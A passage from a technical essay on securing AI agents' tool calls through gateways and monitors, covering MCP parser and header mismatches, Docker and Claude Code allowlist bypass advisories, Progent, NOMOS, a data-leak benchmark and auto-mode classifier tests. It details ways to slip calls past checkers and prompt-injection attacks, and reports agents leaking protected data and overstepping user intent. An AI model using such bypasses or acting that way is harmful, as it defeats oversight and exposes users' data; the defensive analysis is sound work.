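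The flaw's severity score of 7.0 out of 10 is based on no damage to the kit itself and high damage to other systems that rely on it. NVD's *CVE-2026-27896 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, lists the flaw under "interpretation conflict", the class for flaws in which two programs interpret the same input differently.

The developers fixed the problem in version 1.3.1 by switching to a case-sensitive parser. Three weeks after the first advisory, GitHub Advisory Database's *Improper handling of null Unicode character when parsing JSON in github.com/modelcontextprotocol/go-sdk* (2026) described a flaw in the new parser. The parser ignored null characters (invisible characters with the code zero) at the end of a name, so it treated a name followed by nulls as the plain name. If a message contained both forms, the parser used the last one, which could override the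 content that a proxy had checked. This flaw scored 8.2, and version 1.4.1 fixed it. Francesco Lacerenza of the security firm Doyensec reported both flaws.

Both advisories describe only a potential to bypass inspection, and neither mentions an attack on a real system. They are still good evidence that choosing a "correct" parser is a weak defence, because the replacement parser removed the mismatch the developers were targeting but had a different one.

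### Headers that repeat the body

The 28 July 2026 revision of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) deliberately added a second copy of some fields. Under SEP-2243, a numbered proposal to change the specification, a client that uses HTTP copies the method into a header called `Mcp-Method` and the tool's name into `Mcp-Name`. A tool's developer can also mark arguments for copying. In the proposal's example, an `execute_sql` tool marks its `region` argument, and a call for `us-west1` has the header `Mcp-Param-Region: us-west1`. A load balancer can then send the request to the right data centre without parsing the JSON in the body.

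The tool server acts on the body, so a client could get past a proxy that reads only the headers by naming a permitted tool in the header and a forbidden one in the body. SEP-2243 therefore requires every server that processes the body to compare the header and body and reject the request if they differ. This also applies to intermediaries that process the body, but not to those that only forward it.

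Earlier versions of MCP did not require servers to compare these headers with the body, so an attacker could declare an older version and attach headers that nobody would check. The proposal advises proxies that enforce policy on these headers to also read the `MCP-Protocol-Version` header and reject the request if the version is missing or too old. But the client supplies the version header too, so this precaution works only if the server behind the proxy compares the headers with the body.

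Körbächer (2026), in *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28*, welcomes the headers because ordinary network equipment can now enforce rules about tools. A company can limit how often each customer calls `execute_sql`, or block the tool in one region, by matching a header. He writes that companies mostly didn't write such rules when enforcing them required parsing every message body. He urges readers to add the version check immediately. His example configuration, which he labels as illustrative, checks the version on the route for European regions but not on the catch-all route, so an old-version request with no region header would still get through.

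Posta takes a less favourable view in *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?*, published on the site of agentgateway, a gateway that parses bodies. He accepts headers for routing but calls a proxy that bases security decisions on them alone "actively unsafe". In his demonstration, he configured agentgateway to allow one harmless tool, `echo`. A request that named `echo` in both the header and the body went through. When the header named `echo` and the body named another tool, agentgateway rejected the request before it reached the server. It also rejected a request whose header indicated a tool listing but whose body called a tool.

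This is the vendor's own test, with a few handwritten requests, and it shows only that agentgateway makes the comparison. Posta did not run a header-only proxy in front of a server that follows the July rules, and such a server should have caught the same mismatches. He argues that a security team shouldn't depend on the server to catch them, which is a good argument when the servers come from many developers and nobody has tested them all.

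If the server compares the headers with the body, it can also detect when it and the gateway have parsed the body differently. In the weather example, the gateway reads `get_weather` in the body and finds the same name in the header. The server reads `get_time` in the same body, which doesn't match the header, so it rejects the request. This check catches mismatches in the method, the tool's name or a copied argument, provided that both programs read the header the same way. It doesn't cover arguments that the client doesn't copy into the headers.

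HTTP headers can't safely hold accented letters, so the client has to encode a value such as `São Paulo` in Base64, which represents any bytes with plain letters, digits and a few symbols. Körbächer points out that a rule for `São Paulo` will silently fail to match unless the proxy decodes the value first. A header can also be missing. Under Model Context Protocol, a client that has never received a tool's schema should send the call without the argument headers, so a rule that blocks certain values also needs to cover calls with no value.

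The header and the body can match and still both be wrong, for example when they contain another customer's number. The proposal forbids intermediaries from treating header values as trusted input for security decisions, and requires a separate check that the authenticated user may access the resource those values identify.

### A checker that received less than the service

Two programs with identical parsers can still disagree about a message if one of them receives only part of it. Docker, which runs programs in isolated containers, has had this problem with a checker for JSON requests. A background service called the Docker daemon manages the containers, and by default anyone with access to it can give it any command. Docker's *Access authorization plugin* describes an optional restriction, in which the daemon sends a copy of each request to one or more plugins and carries out the request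 only if they all approve.

In 2018, researchers learned that a request with a misleading length could make the daemon send the plugin a copy without the body. A plugin that checked the body for forbidden settings would find none and might approve the request. Docker fixed the flaw, now listed as CVE-2024-41110, in January 2019 but left the fix out of the next series of releases. It noticed the omission in April 2024 and released patches that July.

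The new fix was also incomplete. An attacker could get the same result by sending an oversized request body, according to the GitHub Advisory Database's *Moby has AuthZ plugin bypass when provided oversized request bodies* (2026). (Moby is the open-source project behind Docker.) The developers fixed this flaw, CVE-2026-34040, in version 29.3.1. Exploitation is unlikely according to both advisories, and systems without such plugins were never at risk. However, the 2026 flaw has a severity score of 8.8 because an attacker who succeeds may gain control of the machine that runs the containers.

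Some of what the plugins miss is intentional. The daemon does not forward every type of body to them. For a command such as `exec`, which can open a continuing connection into a container, the plugin checks the initial request but not the data that follows. According to Docker's documentation, calls made through gRPC, another way to send requests to the daemon, do not go to the plugins. An administrator who reads only that the plugin "approves or denies requests" could easily overestimate what it checks.

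A gateway in the path of a tool call is better placed than a Docker plugin, because the server can only receive what the gateway forwards. The gateway loses this advantage if it sends a shortened copy of the message to a separate policy service and lets that service decide. Long messages are normal for agents, since a `write_file` call may contain an entire file. If the policy service has a size limit, the gateway has to refuse any message above it. The gateway also has to distinguish an empty body from one it never received.

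### Who writes the bytes?

Most of these mismatches require an attacker who can choose the exact text of the message. A hostile client can repeat names, vary their case, misstate lengths and send headers that contradict the body. The client might be an outsider's program, or a script the agent has run, if the script can reach the gateway and has the credentials to use it. The first Go advisory refers to a malicious "peer", which could also be a tool server whose replies a gateway tries to filter.

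A model that works through a trusted harness has much less control over the message. The harness normally parses the model's arguments into an object in memory and then writes a new message from that object. Python dictionaries and JavaScript objects hold one value per name, so duplicate names disappear. The harness escapes any quotation mark inside a value, so the model can't use one to end the string early and add another field. The harness also writes the method and the headers.

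OpenAI's API delivers the arguments of a function call as a string of JSON, which the harness has to parse. Anthropic's API delivers an object, although it streams that object as fragments of JSON text. The string form is riskier because several parts of the harness can each parse it separately. If the approval screen and the code that sends the call use different parsers, the user may see different arguments from the ones the server receives, even without a hostile client.

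Repairing faulty JSON increases the risk that the gateway and the tool server read different messages. Models sometimes leave out a bracket or add a stray comma. Instead of asking the model to try again, developers can use libraries that guess the intended structure. The guess is harmless if the harness makes it once, before the check, and discards the original text. If two components repair the same text independently, they may guess differently.

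Even with a careful harness, the model generates the values and often the names of the arguments. Python treats `path` and `Path` as different names, so both survive when the harness writes the new message. A gateway may check only `path`. If the tool server's parser ignores case, the value of `Path` can replace the one the gateway checked. An attacker who has influenced the model through a document could exploit this mismatch without sending a message directly. A schema check may not catch it, because JSON Schema, the language of MCP's input schemas, allows extra names unless the tool's developer forbids them. Large whole numbers can also survive the rewriting.

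### Parse once, then write a new message

The gateway can remove most of these disagreements if it treats the incoming text as raw material and never forwards it:

1. It reads the complete message, up to a fixed size, and refuses anything longer.
2. It parses the message once and refuses duplicate names, invalid characters and whole numbers outside the safe range.
3. It compares every field and argument name exactly with the protocol and the tool's schema, and refuses names that it doesn't know.
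4. It applies the policy to the parsed object.
5. It writes a new message, including the HTTP headers, from that same object and sends it to the server.

Steps 3 and 5 solve different problems. Writing a new message removes duplicates, odd escapes and contradictory headers, but it would copy both `path` and `Path`. Only refusing unknown names removes the variant. Refusing unknown names alone would still require the gateway to detect every oddity in the original text.

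The new message should be in a canonical form, in which the same content always produces the same bytes. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, published as RFC 8785 in 2020, defines one. It removes optional spaces, sorts the names in each object, and fixes how numbers and escaped characters are written. The digest of the call that the user approved must be computed from this canonical text, or it will no longer match when the gateway rewrites the message.

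Strict parsers are becoming easier to get. Go's newer JSON package rejects duplicate names and respects case by default. It is no longer experimental, according to the blog post *encoding/json/v2 Waited Five and a Half Years to Become Go’s Default*. But developers still have to move their programs to the new package to get the stricter rules, since Go's migration guide lists those rules as a reason to migrate.

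A gateway that refuses unknown names needs the current schema of every tool, but under MCP a server can change its tools at any time. When a developer adds an optional argument, calls that use it will fail until the gateway has the new schema. Protocol extensions can fail in the same way. An operator will be tempted to allow unknown names after the first such outage, which would bring back the `Path` problem. Fetching the schema again before refusing a call is safer, as long as the gateway also checks whether the new schema is acceptable.

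Rewriting also invalidates any signature that the harness made over the original bytes, so the harness must sign the canonical form or the server must accept the gateway's signature instead. The gateway must hold the whole message in memory before forwarding any of it. Because the gateway writes every request, a bug in its writing code can change what a tool does. Anderson's requirement that a monitor be small enough to test completely applies to this code as much as to the policy.

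The server's parser can still misread a clean message, but it has far fewer chances to when every name is expected and appears only once. Operators can look for remaining differences by sending the same unusual but harmless messages to the gateway's parser and each server's parser, then comparing the results. SEP-2243 already requires similar tests for headers, covering case, special characters, missing values and mismatches with the body. None of these measures covers the contents of strings. If an argument holds a shell command, the gateway and the server will read the same characters, but the gateway still can't determine what the command does.

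## What can a rule decide when an argument is a command, a query or a program?

Janus was exposed to the first pitfall on Garfinkel's list, replicating the operating system incorrectly, whenever it read a file name. The policy named files by full paths such as `/tmp/foo`, but a program could ask for `../foo`, so Janus had to canonicalize the name, or put it into a standard form, before comparing the two. The Janus developers wrote their own code for this and got it wrong.

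To identify the file that a path refers to, the monitor has to do more than join a relative path to the current directory and work out what each `..` refers to. If the last part of the path is a symbolic link, the monitor also has to decide whether to follow it. A process that has used `chroot`, a call that changes where its file system begins, may get a different `/tmp/foo` from the monitor's. On Linux, `/proc/self/cwd` leads to the current directory of whichever process looks it up, so a monitor that looks it up gets its own directory.

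The developers eventually had the Janus kernel module call the kernel's own path function on behalf of the confined process. This also removed several hundred lines from the policy engine. Garfinkel concludes that developers should do everything possible to avoid duplicating operating-system code in a monitor, because the copy tends to miss rare cases and the kernel changes over time.

Claude Code had a similar flaw in 2025. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package*, it checked whether a path began with the name of the permitted directory instead of comparing canonical paths. With such a check, a rule that allows access to `/work/app` also allows access to files in `/work/app-old`.

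A gateway has this problem with every language embedded in a string argument, such as shell, SQL or Python. The JSON parser only extracts the string. A shell, database or Python interpreter then parses it, and the gateway has to predict the result. Janus could call the kernel's own code, but a gateway usually has no access to the tool server's shell or to the files and variables that the shell will use.

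### From fixed choices to whole programs

How much a rule can decide depends on the type of argument:

| Argument | Example of a rule | What the rule can decide |
|---|---|---|
| Enumerated value | `region` is `eu` or `us` | Everything, because the author can list and examine each value |
| Number | `amount` is at most 100 | The size of this request, if the unit is fixed, but not the total over many calls |
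| Identifier | `to` is `alice` | Which name the agent used, but not who or what has that name now |
| Path | `path` is inside `/srv/reports` | Only the text, until a program with access to the files resolves it |
| URL | the host is `example.org` | The first host contacted, but not redirects or the content returned |
| SQL query | only `SELECT` statements | The statement and the tables it names, after a full parse in that database's dialect, but not what its functions do |
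| Shell command | the first word is `ls` | Very little, unless the rule requires one exact command |
| Whole program | the digest matches a reviewed file | Whether it is the reviewed program, but not what an unfamiliar program will do |

The last row reflects a mathematical limit. Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether running it would have a given effect, such as deleting a file. A gateway can refuse every program it can't analyse, but it will then refuse many harmless ones.

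A rule is sound if it allows only calls that its author meant to allow. Here is one sound rule and one unsound rule:

```
allow send_slack_msg when to == "alice"
allow run_shell when command match "^ls "
```

The first rule is meant to let the agent send messages only to Alice. It is sound as long as `to` is the only argument that affects who gets the message. The second is meant to let the agent list directories, and it accepts any command that begins with `ls` and a space. That includes `ls /tmp; date`, which lists the directory and then runs a second program. Forbidding semicolons would block only this example, because shells have several other ways to start a second command. They can also redirect the output of `ls` so that it overwrites a file. A rule that requires the exact text `ls /srv/reports` is much safer, because its author has only one command to examine.

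### Why shell text is hard to check

Consider a harmless command that copies some spreadsheets into a dated folder:

```
cp "$SRC"/*.csv backup-$(date +%F)/
```

The shell rewrites this text before it starts `cp`. It replaces `$SRC` with the variable's value (expansion), runs `date` and inserts the output (substitution), and then replaces `*.csv` with the names of the matching files. To predict which files `cp` will copy, a gateway would need its own version of the shell's code and an up-to-date copy of the server's variables and directories. Garfinkel warns against duplicating either code or state.

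A pipeline, which feeds the output of one program into the next, can be unsafe even when the gateway recognises every program in it. A user might reasonably permit one program that only reads files and another that only sends its input to a website, but a pipeline that joins them can send a private file to a stranger.

Some programs also run other programs. The command `make test` runs whatever commands the project's Makefile lists under `test`, and a coding agent can usually edit that file. The edit doesn't change the command that the gateway checks, so a rule that allows `make test` allows anything the agent can write into the Makefile.

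### Command allowlists that failed

Claude Code runs some shell commands without asking the user, if its own checks classify them as safe. Between August 2025 and February 2026, public databases listed seven vulnerabilities in which these checks misjudged a command. They fall into several classes:

- The list of safe commands was too broad. GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) describes how an attacker could have a file read and its contents sent over the network without the user's confirmation.
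- The checker misread an apparently simple command. The flaw in GitLab's *CVE-2025-54795* (2025) involved `echo`, which prints text, and the one in GitLab's *CVE-2025-58764* (2025) involved the search tool `rg`. In both cases an untrusted command could run without confirmation.
- The checker mishandled shell syntax and options. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66032* (2025) attributes this flaw to errors with single-letter options and with the variable that controls how the shell splits text into words. An attacker could run arbitrary code.
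- The command contained another language. The text editor `sed` takes instructions in a small language of its own, and the checker parsed them incorrectly. According to OSV's *GHSA-7mv8-j34q-vp7q* (2025), a command that passed as read-only could write to any file on the machine.
- The permitted program could start others. OSV's *GHSA-qgqw-h4xq-7w8w* (2026) reports that untrusted commands could run through `find`, a program for locating files.
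- The checker did not properly validate a pipeline. In the case that OSV's *GHSA-mhg7-666j-cqg4* (2026) describes, a combination of `echo` and `sed` got past the limits on writing files.

According to most of these advisories, a reliable attack requires getting untrusted content into the model's input, for example through a web page or a file in a downloaded project. The advisories describe possible attacks and don't report any actual ones.

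Other agents have had the same kind of flaw. In OpenClaw versions before 2026.5.12, one branch of the code that parsed shell commands skipped the allowlist check, according to a notice reproduced in Corgea's *Duplicate Advisory*. The publisher withdrew the notice only because another advisory already covered the flaw. The number of advisories for Claude Code does not show that it is less safe than its competitors, because a company that discloses its flaws leaves a longer public record.

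Better parsing would have fixed most of these flaws one at a time, but `sed` appears in two advisories eleven weeks apart, with a different error each time. Each permitted program has its own options, and sometimes its own language, that the checker must interpret correctly. The overly broad allowlist is a different kind of mistake, because a checker that parsed perfectly would still have approved the commands on it.

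### Progent: rules over names and arguments

Researchers have had better results with tools whose arguments are simpler. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a policy system in which each rule has an effect (allow or forbid), a tool name, conditions on the tool's arguments, and a fallback. The conditions can compare numbers, look for a value in a list, check an array's length or match a text pattern, and a rule can combine them with "and", "or" and "not". The fallback can stop the agent, ask the user, or return a message that suggests trying something else.

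For each call, Progent does the following:

1. It selects the rules for the named tool.
2. It tests the forbid rules. If the arguments satisfy one, it blocks the call and applies the fallback.
3. It tests the allow rules. If the arguments satisfy one, it passes the call on unchanged.
4. If no rule applies, it blocks the call.

In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent messages to be posted to the user's Slack account. One of those messages contains an attacker's instruction to forward the whole inbox. By this point, the policy lets the agent read 20 recent emails and send Slack messages to the user's own account, but it has no rule for `send_email`, so Progent blocks the forwarding. The agent then posts the summary.

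Writing such a policy by hand for every request would take too long, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes updates as tool results arrive. An attacker who controls a tool result might influence an update, so Progent checks each proposal. If *P* is a policy and *P*(*c*) is what Progent returns for a call *c*, the set of allowed calls is

*A*(*P*) = { *c* | *P*(*c*) = *c* }.

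Progent applies a new policy *P′* automatically only if *A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*), meaning the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. A solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be true, checks this without a language model. Any other update needs approval. Shi and colleagues call this guarantee monotonic confinement.

The researchers tested Progent with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of prompt-injection attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent cut the success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. To simulate a careless user, the system approved every policy expansion automatically. This switches off the confinement guarantee, so these results reflect how well GPT-4o writes policies. When the researchers kept the first policy fixed throughout each AgentDojo run, 2.5% of attacks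 succeeded. When a security-conscious person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions, so reviewing them would take little work.

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete policies, and that a malicious tool result may cause an update to relax those policies. The solver detects every relaxation, which partly addresses the second objection, but somebody still has to recognise which ones are malicious.

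Monotonic confinement also limits only which calls the agent can make, not what those calls do. Suppose the policy allows `run_shell` with the exact command `make test`. If the agent edits the Makefile, the same call can do something new, but *A*(*P*) has not changed, so the solver reports nothing. AgentDojo doesn't test this case because its tools mostly take arguments like recipients, amounts and dates.

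### NOMOS: compiling a written policy

Progent derives its rules from the user's request, which may not contain the facts a rule needs. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) starts from an organization's written policy instead. A language model matches each sentence of the policy to one of a fixed set of conditions that a person has prepared, and ordinary code checks the resulting rules. For example, "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" becomes a rule that blocks `update_reservation_flights` when the reservation is in basic economy. The gate that enforces these rules uses no model at run time. It takes its facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so an agent's claim that the user has approved a transfer has no effect.

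The checks on the rules were necessary. The model proposed 79 rules for an airline's policy, 29 of which had structural defects, and 53 for a retailer's, 7 of which did. Four of the proposed retail rules required the customer to log in before the agent could use any tool, including the tools for logging in, so enforcing them would have blocked every conversation.

On τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer service, the share of state-changing calls that violated the encoded parts of the policy fell from 66.3% to 2.6% for the airline and from 30.8% to 6.9% for the retailer. Yu and colleagues also ran Progent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with the same open-weight model, Gemma 4 26B, as the agent in each condition:

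| Banking tasks | Successful attacks | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 46.5% | 79.2% | 64.9% |
| Progent, automatic policies | 5.6% | 62.5% | 52.1% |
| NOMOS | 0.0% | 70.8% | 67.4% |

NOMOS's developers ran this comparison themselves. The difference between the two systems in the third column is not statistically significant, because there were only 16 banking tasks. Twelve of the 16 successful attacks on Progent occurred in two tasks that asked the agent to pay a bill without naming the recipient's account, so a policy drafted from the request couldn't restrict the recipient. The NOMOS rule allows payments only to accounts that the user has named or paid before, whatever the request says. In one of the two tasks, the genuine account number appeared only in the bill, so NOMOS blocked the legitimate payment too. In 8 of 288 attack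 runs, the agent sent an injected payment to someone the user had paid before, which the NOMOS rule permits.

NOMOS blocks many more legitimate tasks when an agent has to act on names it finds while reading. In the Slack tasks, it cut successful attacks from 70.5% to zero, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. The rule checks whether the user named the channel, person or web address, and in many legitimate tasks the user hasn't.

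A rule can give the wrong result even when the argument is an identifier. In one run with another model, Llama 3.3 70B, an attacker wanted files 1 and 2 deleted. The user's message contained a numbered list, so the gate treated "1" and "2" as files the user had named.

### Known tools and visible targets

Progent and NOMOS both assume that the operator knows what each tool does and that the arguments specify what it will act on. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) identifies this assumption in earlier agent monitors and argues that it fails for shell commands and scripts. Zhou and Zhang's survey also lists knowledge of tool semantics as a key dependency of systems that check calls and arguments.

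Getting an argument's name wrong can disable a rule, even when the tool's arguments are simple. Before Yu and colleagues added a check for this error, their compiler attached a condition on `recipient` to tools without that argument, such as `send_email`, which has `recipients` instead. The condition never found a value, so the rule never blocked anything. All 15 attacks that succeeded on Slack in that version went through a rule with this defect. The repair replaced the condition with a broader one, which stopped the attacks but reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 57.1% to 14.3%.

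### When the model writes a program that calls tools

Some harnesses let the model write a program that calls tools as functions. This saves time, because the model doesn't have to read each result before the next call. An agent that pays small invoices might write:

```python
for invoice in list_invoices(status="unpaid"):
    if invoice.amount <= 50:
        pay_invoice(id=invoice.id, amount=invoice.amount)
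```

A gateway that reads only this text can't determine how many payments the program will make, or to whom. But the harness can run the program in an isolated interpreter where `pay_invoice` only sends an ordinary tool call through the gateway. The gateway then receives a separate call for each payment, with the actual invoice number and amount. It doesn't need to analyze loops or variables, because the interpreter has already evaluated them. Shi and colleagues count a function called from generated code as a tool call, so Progent's rules apply to these calls without modification.

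Each call is as easy to check as before, but supervision is harder. If 400 invoices for 50 euros each are unpaid, the program spends 20,000 euros through calls that each satisfy a 50-euro limit. The model may not see a result until the program has finished, and nobody will carefully review 400 approval requests. The gateway therefore needs limits on totals as well as on single calls. Zhou and Zhang describe ToolFence, which checks that calls stay within a budget and that sensitive argument values come from permitted sources.

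Tracing those sources from the gateway alone is difficult because a program can join, shorten or encode values between two calls. The interpreter can trace them more easily. The CaMeL system runs the model's program in an interpreter that tracks where each value came from. Yu and colleagues report that CaMeL stopped all attacks for some models but reduced the share of tasks completed by 3 to 32 percentage points, depending on the model.

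If the inner calls don't pass through the gateway, it receives a single `run_code` request with the program as a string. Rules for `pay_invoice` never apply, because no message with that name arrives. This can happen by accident. A user can install Progent's proxy mode without changing the agent, but it can't check built-in tools that don't use MCP, which may include a code interpreter. Progent's library mode covers built-in tools, but a developer has to add it to the agent's code.

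### Simpler arguments and what they cost

Tool designers can avoid much of this by not asking the gateway to interpret a language at all. For commands, they can replace the string with a program name and a list of arguments:

```json
{ "program": "git", "args": ["log", "-n", "5"] }
```

The tool server passes the list to the operating system, which starts `git` directly. No shell interprets the text, so dollar signs, asterisks and semicolons can't trigger expansion, substitution or hidden second commands. A program such as `find` can still start other programs, so the gateway still needs rules for each program's options. The agent also loses pipelines and wildcards, so a job that took one line may need several calls, with the intermediate data passing through the model between calls.

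For databases, the equivalent is a parameterized query. A developer writes the query with a placeholder, such as `SELECT total FROM orders WHERE id = ?`, and the agent supplies only the value. The database parses the query without the value, so nothing in the value can become part of the command. If the model writes the query text as well as the values, placeholders don't restrict what it can ask for. A placeholder also can't stand for a table or column name, so the tool has to offer those as a fixed list.

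An agent limited to prepared queries can't answer a question that nobody anticipated. If an agent needs to write its own SQL, the operator can give it a database account with read-only access to certain tables. The database then enforces that limit with its own parser, much as Janus used the kernel's own path function, so the gateway doesn't need to understand the query.

The most general remedy is to replace a broad tool with narrow ones. Instead of `run_shell`, a coding agent could have `read_file`, `search_text` and a `run_tests` tool limited to a fixed set of test suites. Somebody has to write and maintain each tool, and the agent can't install a missing package or try an unusual debugging command unless a tool exists for it. Even a narrow tool can have broad effects, because `run_tests` executes whatever code is in the tests.

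Removing tools can make an agent less able to complete its tasks. With AgentDojo's tool filter, a model chooses which tools the agent will need before each task, and the filter removes the rest. In the banking tests by Yu and colleagues, this reduced successful attacks from 46.5% to 11.8%, but the share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 79.2% to 58.3%. A carefully designed permanent set of tools might do better than one chosen separately for each task.

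A coding agent would be much less useful without a shell, but an agent that pays invoices rarely needs one. Operators can therefore allow free-form commands only in an isolated workspace and use narrow tools for payments, messages and customer records. Some of those tools will still need a field that no list or grammar can restrict, such as the body of an email.

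## Can a gateway check fields written in natural language?

An email body in a tool call corresponds to the bytes that a program passes to `write`, the system call that puts data into an open file or connection. Janus only decided which files and connections a program could open, so a gateway that can't judge an email body gives about the same protection if it limits `send_email` to approved recipients.

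For the programs that Janus confined, this was often enough. A document viewer doesn't need a network connection, and if the monitor refuses it one, it can't send a private file anywhere, whatever bytes it writes. The protection was much weaker for a program that needed both private files and a network connection, such as a mail program. A monitor that ignored the bytes could not stop it from mailing a private file through a permitted server.

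Many useful agents are in the same position as the mail program. An assistant that answers customers has to read their records and send messages. A permitted message to a permitted recipient can do harm by itself. An email body can disclose a salary. A misleading support ticket can lead a help desk to reset the wrong person's password. An instruction to another agent can cause it to pay a false invoice, even if the sending agent has no payment tool.

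A check on such a field may have to do any of three jobs:

- It may have to find forbidden data in the text. Fixed rules can do this for values with a known form, such as a customer's exact account number. They miss the same fact in other words, so a search for "$175,000" won't find "a bit under two hundred grand".
- It may have to judge whether the message serves the user's purpose. Fixed rules can't read a purpose from prose, and can only restrict the things around it, such as who may receive the text and for which task. Even a correct judgement that a message is relevant doesn't settle whether the agent may send it. Zhou and Zhang make this distinction about Task Shield, which checks whether an action contributes to the user's task.
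- It may have to predict what a receiving agent will do with an instruction. No rule about the text alone can do this, because the result also depends on the receiver's model, its other instructions and its tools. But a rule can keep untrusted text out of the place where the receiver looks for instructions.

### Valid calls that disclose too much

*The Claws in Plain Sight* examines how to find forbidden data. In its benchmark, an agent drafts a product offer for an invented company. The agent is given a customer's age, gender, income bracket and occupation, which it may read but not pass on for this purpose. The tool has fields that could hold these values. An attacker controls a memo that describes all four as required, with pressure ranging from none to an override by a supposed compliance lead.

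The researchers combined six levels of pressure with four levels of privacy instruction and ran each combination once on each of five models, for a total of 120 sessions. They captured the calls locally and sent nothing. They counted a session as a leak if any of the four values appeared in the arguments.

| Privacy instruction to the model | Sessions with a leak |
|---|---|
| None | 20 of 30 (66.7%) |
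| Use no more data than necessary | 18 of 30 (60.0%) |
| Do not send these four fields | 14 of 30 (46.7%) |
| The same, and this rule outranks any memo | 8 of 30 (26.7%) |

In the first row, the models had never received the rule they broke, so the other three rows are better evidence of disobedience. Across those three rows, models leaked in 40 of 90 sessions. Under the strictest instruction, the two DeepSeek models never leaked, but the three Claude models still leaked in 8 of 18 sessions. When a model leaked, it sent an average of 3.25 of the profile's four values.

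Leak rates for individual models ranged from 20.8% to 75.0%, but the models can't be reliably ranked because each had only 24 sessions, all with the same task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, with five leaks in 24 sessions, but the test software could recover arguments from only 14 of its responses, so the other ten could not count as leaks. Its rate among the 14 readable responses would be 36%.

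The researchers also searched the models' prose for signs that a model had noticed the conflict and made an exception. The DeepSeek models leaked in 26 sessions, and neither of the two markers for an exception appeared in any of them. An agent's explanation may not mention the disclosure, so a monitor has to read the tool call's arguments.

### Examining every leaf

The study's proposed monitor does this after the model has written the call and before the tool runs. It takes the destination and the permitted fields from the tool's registration, and the purpose from the active task. It ignores any claim of authority in a memo or in the arguments themselves. Then it works through the nested JSON to each leaf, meaning a value that is not itself an object or a list, and searches for three things:

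1. exact copies of protected values
2. canaries, which are invented values that an operator plants in private data so that their appearance elsewhere reveals a leak
3. the outputs of registered transformations

The transformations handle derived values. Suppose an operator registers a function `income_to_tier` that turns an income of $175,000 into `premium`. The monitor then links `premium` to the customer's income. If the policy allows income to be used for financing but not for marketing, the monitor blocks a marketing call that contains `premium`, even though the call doesn't include the income itself.

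This covers only derivations that somebody has registered, and according to the paper, it misses arbitrary paraphrases. Short values can also cause false matches. An age of 34 may match an order for 34 chairs, and `premium` may describe a type of paper. The paper describes a planned comparison of false positives with those of other defences but gives no results, and its only test of the monitor is the small replay of calls to a local stand-in. The benchmark also had separate fields for age and income, which are easier to check than a paragraph of prose.

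A separate experiment tested whether models leak income by choosing a different product tier. The researchers gave the two DeepSeek models three incomes and prohibited them from using this information. The models chose `standard` in all 60 calls. When the policy allowed them to base the tier on income, they did so correctly in all 30 calls, so the tier field could have revealed income in the other 60.

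The same experiment shows that a gateway can't detect a leak by changing the secret and checking whether the message changes. The messages differed in 58 of 60 pairs of calls with different incomes, but they also differed, mostly in wording, in all 120 pairs with the same income.

### Asking a second model

A second language model can recognise paraphrases and infer the user's purpose. The largest published tests of this approach are of auto mode in Claude Code, which uses model-based classifiers to approve or block actions instead of asking the user. Anthropic wants it to catch actions like those in its incident log, such as agents deleting remote branches after misreading an instruction and uploading an engineer's access token to an internal cluster. In August 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode had become the default on four subscription plans (*Auto mode is now the default in Claude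 Code*).

gu-log (2026) summarizes Anthropic's evaluation from March. The first stage of the classifier wrongly stopped 8.5% of 10,000 real tool calls, and the full system only 0.4%. The extra checking also let more harmful actions through. On 52 real "overeager" actions, in which an agent had gone beyond what the user intended, the miss rate rose from 6.6% to 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out, it rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. A developer can therefore trade interruptions for misses, but these results don't show a way to reduce both.

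Two later tests had very different results. Hyrax reports that the classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while human testers blocked only 143. The testers' block rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an independent stress test in which auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that exceeded the agent's permission.

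| Test of auto mode | Harmful actions missed | Harmless actions blocked | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls | – | 0.4% | gu-log |
| 52 real overeager actions | 17% | – | gu-log |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% | – | gu-log |
| 1,053 dangerous commands | 11% | – | Hyrax |
| 253 actions in the stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% | BestHub |

The stress test deliberately placed permitted and forbidden targets next to each other in jobs such as cleaning up old branches. A command to delete a branch looks the same whether or not the user meant that branch. BestHub adds that another Claude model labelled the actions and people verified its labels, so some of the disagreement may come from the labels. Anthropic's 17% rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9% to 30%.

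All five rows concern a coding agent, so they are only a rough guide to how well a model would judge an email body. The stress test is probably the closest in difficulty, because a harmful email often differs from a proper one in a single detail.

A second model that checks the call is also exposed to the text that misled the first. According to *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code*, Auto Mode's classifier doesn't see the results of tool calls, so that instructions hidden in a file or web page can't influence it. This blocks the most direct route, but the classifier still has to read the proposed call, which will contain an attacker's paragraph if the agent has copied one into an email body. Without the results, the classifier also can't check whether a recipient's address came from the user's contacts or from the attacker's page.

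### VeriGuard: a proof that depends on a model's reading

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, give the model a narrower job at run time. A user first describes a security rule in ordinary language. A language model turns it into a Python function *p*, a list of the arguments that *p* needs, and formal conditions that *p* should satisfy. After a round of questions to the user and automatic tests, a program verifier tries to prove

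{*C*<sub>pre</sub>} *p* {*C*<sub>post</sub>},

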